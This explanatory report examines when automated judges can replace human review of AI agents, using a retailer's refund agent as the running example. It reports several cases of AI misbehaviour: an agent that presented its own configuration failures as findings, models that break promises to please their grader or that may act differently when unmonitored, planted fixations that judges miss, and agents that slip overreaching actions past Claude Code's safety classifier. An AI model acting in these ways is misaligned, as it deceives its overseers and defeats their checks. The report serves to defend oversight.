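Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found that experienced Claude Code users were more likely than new users to let the agent run with full automatic approval, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

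That account is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop supervising. It doesn't show that monitoring is safer, because the study didn't measure how many errors users caught or missed. Anthropic reports that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action.

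The heavy users in the comparison may also have worked differently from other users from the beginning. The study covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. Software is also unusually easy to monitor because people can run code to see whether it works, while someone supervising an agent's refunds has no equivalent test.

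People's sense of control is a poor measure of whether they catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. Yan's participants reported high control under all three permission systems tested, including one in which they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions put to them.

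### Loss of skill

Fatigue within a session may pass after a rest, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because using agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight needs. People who delegate a task practise it less, so they become worse at recognising when the result is wrong. They also lose track of what the system is doing, just as its growing competence makes errors rarer and harder to spot.

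Some of their evidence comes from experienced developers supervising coding agents, who treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other tasks, and includes an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies, brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model, and users' own accounts. Loss of skill is therefore a serious possibility among agents' reviewers, but its likely size and speed are unknown.

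Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that can arise when developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them. A tired reviewer who approves anything fluent then rewards the agent for confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review harder. One safeguard is to compare approvals with an independent measure of review quality before training on them.

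Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions while a long plan unfolds. That explains why adapting is harder, but not why it would fail, and the February study suggests that users do change how they supervise. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that people seldom read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them.

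The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch the system and take over when it fails. But manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time an emergency requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

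Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log didn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A supervisor who works through a refund is in a better position than those operators, because each review gives them practice in the judgement that reviewing requires. The danger grows if supervisors only glance at the agent's explanation, or if the retailer hires new supervisors who have never settled a refund.

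### Estimating a catch rate from 40 seeded errors

Airports routinely measure security officers' attention to rare events. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that projects stored images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Many countries require this software, and airports also use it to identify officers who miss too many of the images. Mitchell and colleagues propose testing the people who review agents' work in the same way, by planting known errors in the output.

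The retailer can do this with its audit sample. Over three months, supervisors read 900 ordinary returns. Software mixes in 40 seeded errors based on real mistakes from the trial, and supervisors catch 28. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 55% to 82%.

Among the 900 genuine returns, supervisors record 18 errors, all confirmed by a colleague. That is 2.0%, comfortably below the 3% limit. Dividing by the catch rate gives

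2.0% ÷ 0.70 = 2.9%.

The 95% interval for the true error rate is about 1.7% to 4.7%, allowing for chance in both the sample and the catch rate. Without the correction, it would have been 1.3% to 3.1%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 18 recorded errors, so quadrupling the seeds to 160 would narrow the interval only to about 1.8% to 4.6%. Forty seeds are enough here, and reviewing them costs €48.

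An average catch rate can be misleading when some errors are much harder to see than others. For example, half the seeded errors might be wrong amounts and half might be refunds paid after the returns deadline.

| Type of error | Seeded | Caught | Catch rate | Recorded among real returns | Estimated true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 20 | 18 | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| Past the deadline | 20 | 10 | 50% | 9 | 18 |
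| Total | 40 | 28 | 70% | 18 | 28 |

Correcting each type separately gives 28 errors in 900, or 3.1%, just above the limit. Neither method accounts for types of error that nobody thought to seed.

Seeded cases also have to look real, because a reviewer who can tell that a case was planted will catch it without being any better at catching real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that screeners who rated a representative sample of the projected weapon images found artefacts in 24% of them. Seeded refunds need plausible customers, ordinary wording and no special reference numbers. The software must block their payment whatever the supervisor decides, and leave them out of the agent's error count.

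The 40 seeded errors raise the share of errors in what the supervisors read from about 3% to 7%, which probably makes the supervisors more alert and so more likely to catch errors. If so, the estimate of how often they catch errors holds only while seeding continues at the same rate. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The retailer can reduce that risk by telling supervisors that it plants errors and identifying each one after they have decided on it.

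A reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seed, so a perfect catch rate doesn't prove good judgement. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes of a screening decision, in which a threat is caught or missed and a safe item is cleared or wrongly stopped. In Wauters's game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The retailer should record both supervisors' catch rate and how often they reject correct refunds.

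Forty seeds are also too few to measure individual performance reliably. With four supervisors, each sees ten, and someone who catches seven could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed seeds to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They caution that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming for a good score once managers judge them by it.

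### Blind second reviews

Reviewers can also lean towards whatever the agent recommends. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked on a policy question with an AI coding agent. On each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

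Both options in the trial were reasonable, so it measured deference rather than missed errors. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the company's summary of the trial, questions whether experts make the decisions that matter when they work with an agent. A second supervisor who reads the agent's case for a refund may defer to it as much as the first did. The second review should therefore be blind, so that the supervisor decides from the customer's request and the records alone.

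Two independent reviews of the same cases also provide an estimate of what both reviewers missed. Suppose Anna and Ben each review 200 damage claims. Anna finds 42 errors, Ben finds 40, and 30 appear on both lists. Anna caught 30 of Ben's 40, so her catch rate is about 75%. The estimated total is

42 × 40 ÷ 30 = 56 errors.

Together they found 52, which leaves about four undetected. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recapturing animals. It assumes that an error Anna misses is no harder for Ben to find than any other. In practice some errors are hard for everyone to find, so the true number missed is probably higher. If both have misunderstood the returns policy, the estimate leaves out every error they both miss as a result.

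Simple agreement between supervisors has the same weakness as a judge's agreement with them: when errors are rare, it can be high by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Anna and Ben agreed on 178 of 200 claims, or 89%. Given how often each of them flags claims, they would agree on 67.4% by chance, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.674) ÷ 0.326 = 0.66. A falling kappa suggests that reviewers are becoming careless or that the policy has become unclear. Reading their disagreements together is the quickest way to tell which.

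### Limits on workload and unaided practice

Sending more cases to reviewers can reduce the number of errors they stop. Suppose 500 refunds contain ten errors, and software can pick out 50 refunds that contain seven of them. A fresh supervisor who catches 80% of the errors in those 50 would stop five or six. If fatigue from reading all 500 cut that rate to 40%, the supervisor would stop only four. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this pattern in a model of coding agents, where safety is highest when people review only some of the actions. The model applies assumptions about fatigue to scored actions and isn't based on observing reviewers, so the retailer can't use it to work out how many refunds to send for review.

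Seeded errors can help to show when supervisors' attention fades during a session. If supervisors caught 17 of the 20 errors seeded early in a session and 11 of the 20 seeded late, shorter sessions would be worth trying, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Until it has more data, the retailer could limit sessions to half an hour, or ten refunds. The half hour is Bainbridge's figure for watching a nearly static display, so it is only a starting point. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that attention may also be fading if supervisors spend less and less time on each case while their approval rate stays the same.

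Poor incentives can undo these measures. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving the agent's work, and that managers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A supervisor whose bonus depends on refunds cleared per hour has a reason to approve quickly, even in a short session.

Bainbridge proposed that operators preserve their skill by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that was impractical. The equivalent for the retailer is to have each supervisor settle five refunds a week from the original request, without the agent's help. This takes each supervisor at least 15 minutes a week. New supervisors need more practice, since they have no earlier experience to maintain. If the agent decides the same five cases separately, the retailer can also compare its decisions with those of a supervisor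 who hasn't seen them.

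## Deciding when automated evaluation can replace human evaluation

Suppose a manager at the retailer proposes that the automated judge take over reviewing from the supervisors. The proposal could rest on four different claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other | Several people and the judge label the same random cases independently | They may all make the same mistakes |
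| The judge catches at least as many errors | Seeded errors, or real errors confirmed from better records | Nobody may have thought to seed the worst errors |
| Results are no worse without people | Random assignment of cases to review with and without people, then a comparison of the harm that follows | The harm may be too rare or too slow to appear |
| All this will stay true | Anchor sets, a continuing human sample, and a new test after each change | The judge may change between checks |

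### Comparing the judge with each reviewer

A judge that agrees with supervisors 88% of the time may be poor or excellent, depending on how often supervisors agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns that comparison into a yes-or-no test, in which the judge and at least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen cases.

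1. Set one person aside. On each case, compare that person's answer and the judge's answer with the answers of the remaining people.
2. Count the share of cases in which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share in which the person matches them at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a margin, ε, from the person's share, because human labels cost more. The paper uses 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
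4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share.
5. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Anna, Ben and a third supervisor, Carla, each decide 100 damage claims. With three people and yes-or-no answers, the judge and a supervisor tie in how closely they match the other two supervisors, except in two situations. If all three supervisors agree and the judge dissents, each supervisor is closer to the other two than the judge is. If one supervisor dissents and the judge sides with the other two, the judge is closer to those two than the dissenter is.

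| Supervisor | Claims where the judge is closer | Claims where the supervisor is closer | p-value at ε = 0.2 | p-value at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 9 | Below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Ben | 5 | 9 | Below 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Carla | 4 | 9 | Below 0.001 | 0.08 |

The judge beats all three supervisors at the margin for experts but none at the margin for crowd workers. The retailer therefore has to choose the margin before it sees the labels, as it does with an agent's pass mark. A margin of 0.2 is generous because it accepts a judge even when the claims on which the judge disagrees with a unanimous panel outnumber those on which it corrects a given supervisor by almost 20 per 100.

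Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten sets of human labels. On nine of them, at least one of six models passed with some style of prompt. The models are now old, but their results on images of skin lesions should still guide anyone who uses the test. All the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a border was irregular. A judge can likewise be fit to check a refund's amount but not whether a photograph shows real damage, so the retailer should test the judge on each question separately.

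The basic test is also unreliable when errors are rare. Suppose three supervisors review 100 ordinary returns. All three reject the same two, and each supervisor alone rejects one more. A judge that accepts everything disagrees with all three supervisors on two returns and agrees with the majority against each supervisor on one. The difference in shares is 0.01, so the judge passes easily, even at a margin of 0.1, although it catches no errors. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for such unbalanced labels, which a retailer testing ordinary returns would need.

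### Replacing one member of a panel

The alternative annotator test needs the same people to label every case, which is hard to arrange when supervisors work shifts. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version in November that removes this requirement. It asks whether a panel of two people and a model agrees no worse than a panel of three people. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

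R = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers.

The computer draws a random sample of the labelled cases, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each. It calculates R for those labels, then replaces one label per case with the model's and calculates R again. It repeats this many times (300 in the paper's experiments) and each time records

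(R_mixed − R_human) + 0.1 × (1 − R_human).

The last term is the margin, which lets the model increase disagreement by up to a tenth. The model passes if at least 95% of the recorded values are above zero.

This test gives a different result from the expert margin on the 100 damage claims. Suppose the supervisors split two to one on 18 claims and reject 31% of claims on average. Their observed disagreement, counted over pairs of supervisors, is 12%. Chance would produce about 43%, so R_human is 0.72. The judge disagrees with a unanimous panel on nine claims. It also sides with the majority in 12 of the 18 splits, which removes the disagreement in some of them when it replaces the dissenter. On balance, observed disagreement rises to about 15% and R_mixed falls to 0.64. The judge fails because this loss of 0.08 exceeds the margin of 0.03.

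If the judge disagreed with a unanimous panel on only three claims, R_mixed would be 0.73, slightly higher than for the supervisors alone. With 100 claims, the judge would still probably fail, because chance could explain such a small gain. It would need about 300 claims to pass. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 cases are often enough, but that more are needed when there are only two possible answers. Because the measure corrects for chance, the judge that accepts everything no longer passes. On the 100 ordinary returns above, that judge would lower R from 0.66 to 0.32.

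In simulations with 100 cases and known right answers, the test accepted 88% of models that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. With the standard prompt, 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed. The number rose to 95 when they counted a pairing as passing if it passed with any of up to five prompting methods, although that gives each pairing several chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model, with every model passing on sentiment in restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasiveness.

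One dataset, of everyday photographs, had correct answers that didn't come from the reviewers being tested. People were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test in cases where people's mistakes are mostly random slips.

The test's verdict means little when people barely agree. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass overall without reflecting the views of every group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the reviewers together, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

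### Errors that people and the judge share

Both tests use people's answers as the standard, so neither can detect an error that the people and the judge both make. The tests can also reject a judge for being more accurate than the people it would replace. Suppose 5 of the 100 damage claims use photographs of old damage and all three supervisors accept them. A judge that recognises the old damage would disagree with the supervisors on those five claims and score worse than one that accepts them.

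The tests also don't show whether the judge could replace all three people on the panel. A pass supports replacing one label of three, with two people still on the panel. If the retailer filled every seat with copies of the same judge, the panel would agree almost perfectly, right or wrong. The tests also don't weight errors by the amount of money at stake, so a dissent about €5 counts as much as one about €900.

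Finding shared errors requires evidence that doesn't come from the reviewers. For instance, the warehouse could inspect the returned goods for 50 random claims and compare its findings with everyone's decisions. Seeded errors help too. In the retailer's three-month test, the supervisors caught 28 of 40. Suppose the judge scores the same 40 and catches 32, including 24 that the supervisors also caught.

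| | Judge caught | Judge missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors caught | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Supervisors missed | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 40 |

The judge's catch rate is ten percentage points higher than the supervisors', with a 95% interval from 7 points lower to 27 points higher. The judge is therefore unlikely to be much worse, but it hasn't been shown to be better. If the judge replaced the supervisors, the retailer would miss four seeds that only the supervisors caught. Together, they would catch 36 of the 40. The seeds must be cases that nobody has used to tune the judge.

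### Judges related to the agent

Self-evaluation is the hardest case because the agent is likely to make the same errors when checking its work as when doing it, such as misinterpreting a rule.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran. The model set the token limit for answers too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An evaluator that shared its understanding of the experiment would have accepted the report.

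In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A similar bias in the retailer's judge would matter most when comparing the agent's letters with those of staff, because the judge could recommend the agent for work that people do better.

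Epoch AI still automates tasks when the evidence supports it. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Staff set the standard and established that the model met it, so the decision to automate didn't depend on the model's assessment of its own charts.

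A judge can also inherit blind spots from its base model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on one-billion-parameter models with planted fixations, one on Italian food and another on military submarines. The researchers used these models to build oracles, which read another model's internal activity and report what it contains. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation planted in its own base model but could detect the other one. Because the models were small and their fixations artificial, the result shows that a judge can inherit a blind spot but doesn't show how often larger judges do.

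### Agents that learn what the judge rewards

An agent can also learn to satisfy its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what their grader rewards even when the people they work for want something else. This is normally impossible to tell, because a model aiming to please the grader and one aiming to do the job behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work.

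The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of it, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

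| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been a weaker test, because models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and answered accordingly. A separate experiment compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the trained version.

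These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the task forced a choice that ordinary work rarely requires, so the percentages don't predict how a released agent will behave. Højmark and colleagues do explain why a good score can be weak evidence. A model of this kind may do well in every evaluation but act differently when oversight is absent or flawed. They also count a monitor used after release as a grader, so an agent could learn to satisfy the judge that checks its refunds.

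A judge becomes a less reliable check when developers train the agent on its scores, even if the agent has no concept of a grader. Suppose an agent gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and its judge catches 350 of the errors. Training then removes nine-tenths of the errors that the judge catches and none of the 150 that it misses, leaving 185. The agent has improved, but the judge now catches only 35 of the 185 errors, or 19%. If the retailer still assumes that the judge catches 70% of errors, it will estimate 50 errors (35 ÷ 0.7), or 0.5% of decisions, when the true rate is 1.85%. Rewriting the agent's instructions until its decisions pass the judge has the same effect. The retailer should therefore use one judge to improve the agent and another, which developers never optimise against, to check it. It also needs fresh human labels to measure the second judge's errors.

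A judge from another developer is less likely to favour the agent's style or share its quirks. How much this helps depends on why judges miss errors. If two judges each miss 30% of errors independently, both miss only 9%. But if half of each judge's misses are errors that no judge could find, because the records lack the necessary facts, both miss about 18%, even if they miss the other errors independently. Switching to another developer's judge doesn't supply a missing purchase date or clarify an ambiguous returns policy. It also doesn't stop an agent from learning what the new judge rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of grader-pleasing in models from more than one developer.

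### A closed-loop evaluation system

Some systems also try to automate checking the judge. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, Ren and Ahn (2026) describe one they tested on SharpInsight, a business-analysis agent run by their own team. Language models answer small yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether a response reached a conclusion, and fixed rules turn the answers into scores. An inner loop corrects the evaluation, while an outer loop turns findings into changes to the agent and blocks any new version that does significantly worse on any component.

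In the inner loop, two models answer each question independently, and the question counts only if their agreement (kappa) is at least 0.60. The system set aside the question of whether the agent overclaimed because its kappa was 0.21. Breaking judgements into small questions made them more consistent. Kappa rose from 0.63 when the two models labelled a conversation's outcome directly to 0.81 when rules derived the outcome from their answers to smaller questions.

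The models agreed with each other even when they were all missing the same evidence. To save money, the system at first gave them only the beginning and end of long reports, a median of about 6% of the text. From these extracts, the models judged 18 of 20 reports free of contradictions, and the question about contradictions passed the agreement check. When they read the full text, they judged only one report free of contradictions. An audit of how much evidence the models received revealed the problem.

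For the outer loop, Ren and Ahn first checked for false alarms by splitting users at random into two groups and comparing them. A test that treated every exchange as independent found a false difference in 98% of the splits, compared with 4.5% for a test that accounted for repeated exchanges with the same user. They then planted defects in logged conversations and found that the system had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 3.2 percentage points in failed deliveries, from a normal rate of 3.6%. Such a rise would nearly double the rate, and the system would often miss smaller ones. The fixes it generated for the agent are not yet live, so nobody knows whether the outer loop improves real work.

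People still have to decide what the rules mean. SharpInsight's instructions let it name the company behind it when a user asks in depth. Ren and Ahn took this to mean that it shouldn't volunteer the name, and they counted 134 answers that did. Another reader could call those answers acceptable, and agreement between models can't show which reading the company intended. People also need to supply labels that don't come from the models. The paper recommends a jury of models from different families, but both models in its agreement check were versions of Claude.

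### Claude Code's automatic approvals

Anthropic has replaced most human approvals in Claude Code, a widely used product, with a classifier that allows or blocks riskier actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without this check. This feature, called auto mode, has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August.

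According to Anthropic's March article, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier to allow an action, and hostile instructions in a web page don't reach the classifier. The version described in March ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agent. Withholding the agent's reasoning removes one way the classifier could pick up the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't remove blind spots that both models already have. Without the tool results, though, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels a job the user never named looked up the job number or invented it.

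The check has two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower review with written reasoning reconsiders only what the filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts unnecessary blocks by about 95%, but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. The measured miss rate is 17%, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

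After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user, who then approves actions by hand. If no user is present, the software ends the run. This fallback depends on how well the user reviews actions, and testers in Anthropic's own experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

That experiment supports the claim that the classifier catches more than inattentive people do. To support the claim that results are no worse, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that allow such use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions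 with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and the article doesn't report how often each kind gets flagged, so the percentages don't show which kind is seriously harmful more often overall. If 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones were flagged, for example, the same percentages would mean about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven automatic ones.

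Users also choose their mode, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if manual review works better. In addition, if the grading model misses the same dangers as the classifier, it will miss the harm that auto mode lets through, and the 2.4% will be too low.

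None of this shows that auto mode is worse. In an exercise with Anthropic, Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic dangerous actions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement also held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier is very probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise skip all checks or approve every prompt unread. Anthropic concedes in its March article that the classifier is arguably a step back for a careful reviewer, and in its August article it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

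Some users keep human review for actions that affect other people, as well as for those that affect infrastructure. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks each review of a colleague's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages and emails to others. In both cases, a mistake would reach someone who never agreed to work with the agent.

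### A randomised test from breast screening

A Swedish trial of breast screening avoided the problems of selection and model grading. It tested the same kind of decision, how to reallocate human review when software can do part of the work, although the software wasn't a language model. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

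Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results showed that it reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

Those later diagnoses are the most useful part of the design for anyone planning to reduce review, because they reveal cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed. Checking whether the two agree can't reveal those cancers. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the difference in detection can't come from radiologists using AI on easier cases. But the trial doesn't support removing people, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

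The retailer could run a similar trial by randomly assigning refunds to review by a supervisor or by the judge alone. It would then use stock counts, reversals and complaints to compare how many payments were wrong in each group. If about 2% are wrong in both groups, the trial would need about 2,400 refunds per group for an 80% chance of showing that the judge's group is less than one percentage point worse. At 435 ordinary returns a day, that would take 11 days, which is practical for common, low-cost errors. A trial is much harder for the severe errors that matter most. For one that affects 0.2% of refunds, with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, it would need about 25,000 refunds per group, which would take nearly four months.

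### What to automate and what to keep

One argument for replacing human evaluation is that people perform poorly as routine approvers. Requiring approval from someone who reads nothing protects nobody, and software can check every case. Replacement also gives people time for more useful work. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, and an engineer who answers fewer prompts has more time to read the finished code.

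People are needed less for their accuracy than to decide what counts as an error and to change that definition when the business changes. One person's error also affects fewer cases. If one of four supervisors misapplies a rule, that supervisor gets about a quarter of the cases under that rule wrong, whereas an automated judge that misapplies it gets all of them wrong. Finally, the retailer needs some human reviews to measure the automated judge's errors.

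These arguments support replacing people as routine approvers much sooner than as auditors. An automated check can take over approvals once it catches at least as many errors as people do and a trial finds no added harm. The random audit should continue, because it provides the evidence that the check still works. Repeating an agreement test after each change to the judge is affordable, since having three supervisors label 100 cases at €1.20 a review costs €360.

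How far automated evaluation can replace human evaluation depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone can check the result against something other than opinion, and how independent the automated evaluator is of the agent.

| Stakes | Can records or tests verify the result? | Judge | What to automate | What people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, reversible | Yes | Independent of the agent | Approval | A random sample and the definition of an error |
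| Low, reversible | No | Independent of the agent | Approval, after an agreement test and a trial | A larger random sample, decided blind |
| Low, reversible | Either | Related to the agent or used to train it | Filtering out suspicious cases | A random sample of the cases it accepts |
| High or irreversible | Yes | Independent of the agent | Verification of facts, with power to block | Approval of each action, and seeded errors to test reviewers |
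| High or irreversible | No | Any | A second opinion after the person decides | Approval of each action |
| Any | Either | The agent itself | Nothing beyond correcting its own drafts | All evaluation |

For the retailer's damage claims, the judge isn't ready to take over even part of the approval. Of 50 claims a day, 15 are wrong. If supervisors read every claim and catch 75% of errors, they stop about 11. If they read only the claims that the judge rejects, and the judge catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of valid claims, they would read about 12 claims a day instead of 50, which saves €45. But they would stop only about eight errors, and the three or so additional errors they miss would cost about €135.

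## Who may reduce human review and who answers for it

Cutting review can save one department money while costing another. When the retailer moved 435 ordinary returns a day from full review to a random sample of 13, its operations team saved about €506 a day on the 422 checks it no longer paid for. At the trial's 2.2% error rate, supervisors who caught every error in those 422 returns would have prevented about €371 of losses a day, so the company gains about €135 a day. At 4.3%, the top of the trial's 95% interval, the losses would be about €726 and the company would lose about €220 a day. If another department's budget covers the wrong refunds, the operations team saves €506 a day in both cases.

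That team should therefore propose the change, since it knows the work, but approval should come from someone whose budget and bonus don't depend on the saving, such as the head of risk. But a head of risk who gets the blame for wrong refunds and never sees the wage bill may keep full review long after it costs more than it saves. Refusals should therefore need written reasons too, and an executive who answers for both budgets should settle disagreements.

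| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Propose less review | Operations manager | Supplies the trial results and the costs |
| Approve it | Head of risk | For one stratum, until a fixed date |
| Restore full review | Any supervisor on duty | At once, without permission |
| End the restored review | Head of risk | After a new trial |
| Settle a disagreement | Executive responsible for both budgets | Gives written reasons |

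Restoring review should be easier than reducing it because restoring it unnecessarily costs much less than restoring it late. If a supervisor restores full review for a day and nothing is wrong, the retailer loses about €135 and some customers wait longer for their money. If the error rate has jumped to 20% and the supervisor spends a day looking for a manager with authority to act, the retailer pays out about €3,400 in wrong refunds.

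Matthew Arthurs's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, argues that organisations should settle such decision rights before they choose an audit percentage. It separates decisions that a machine may make, decisions on which it advises a named person, and decisions that stay with people. It describes an insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the share that people review falls from 10% to 5%. Arthurs thinks this weakens the control. He is right if the purpose is to prevent harm, because the number of decisions nobody reads rises from 900 a week to 4,750. But the review now measures the error rate better, because people read 250 decisions a week instead of 100.

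### What the record must hold

The person who approves a reduction in human review should sign a record that would let someone unfamiliar with the decision check it later. One example of such a decision is the retailer's return of exchanges to sampling after it repaired its price tool.

| Item | Entry for exchanges |
|---|---|
| Scope | Exchanges only, with the current model, price tool and returns policy |
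| Error definition | A wrong item, a wrong price or a wrong refusal under that policy |
| Acceptable error rate | 5% |
| Trial result | 7 errors in 300 new cases, with at most 8 allowed |
| Reviewers' catch rate | Measured with seeded errors, with its interval |
| Sampling plan | 40 random exchanges a day for a month, then 20 |
| Alarm limit | CUSUM with a 2% baseline, set to detect 6%, threshold 9.21 |
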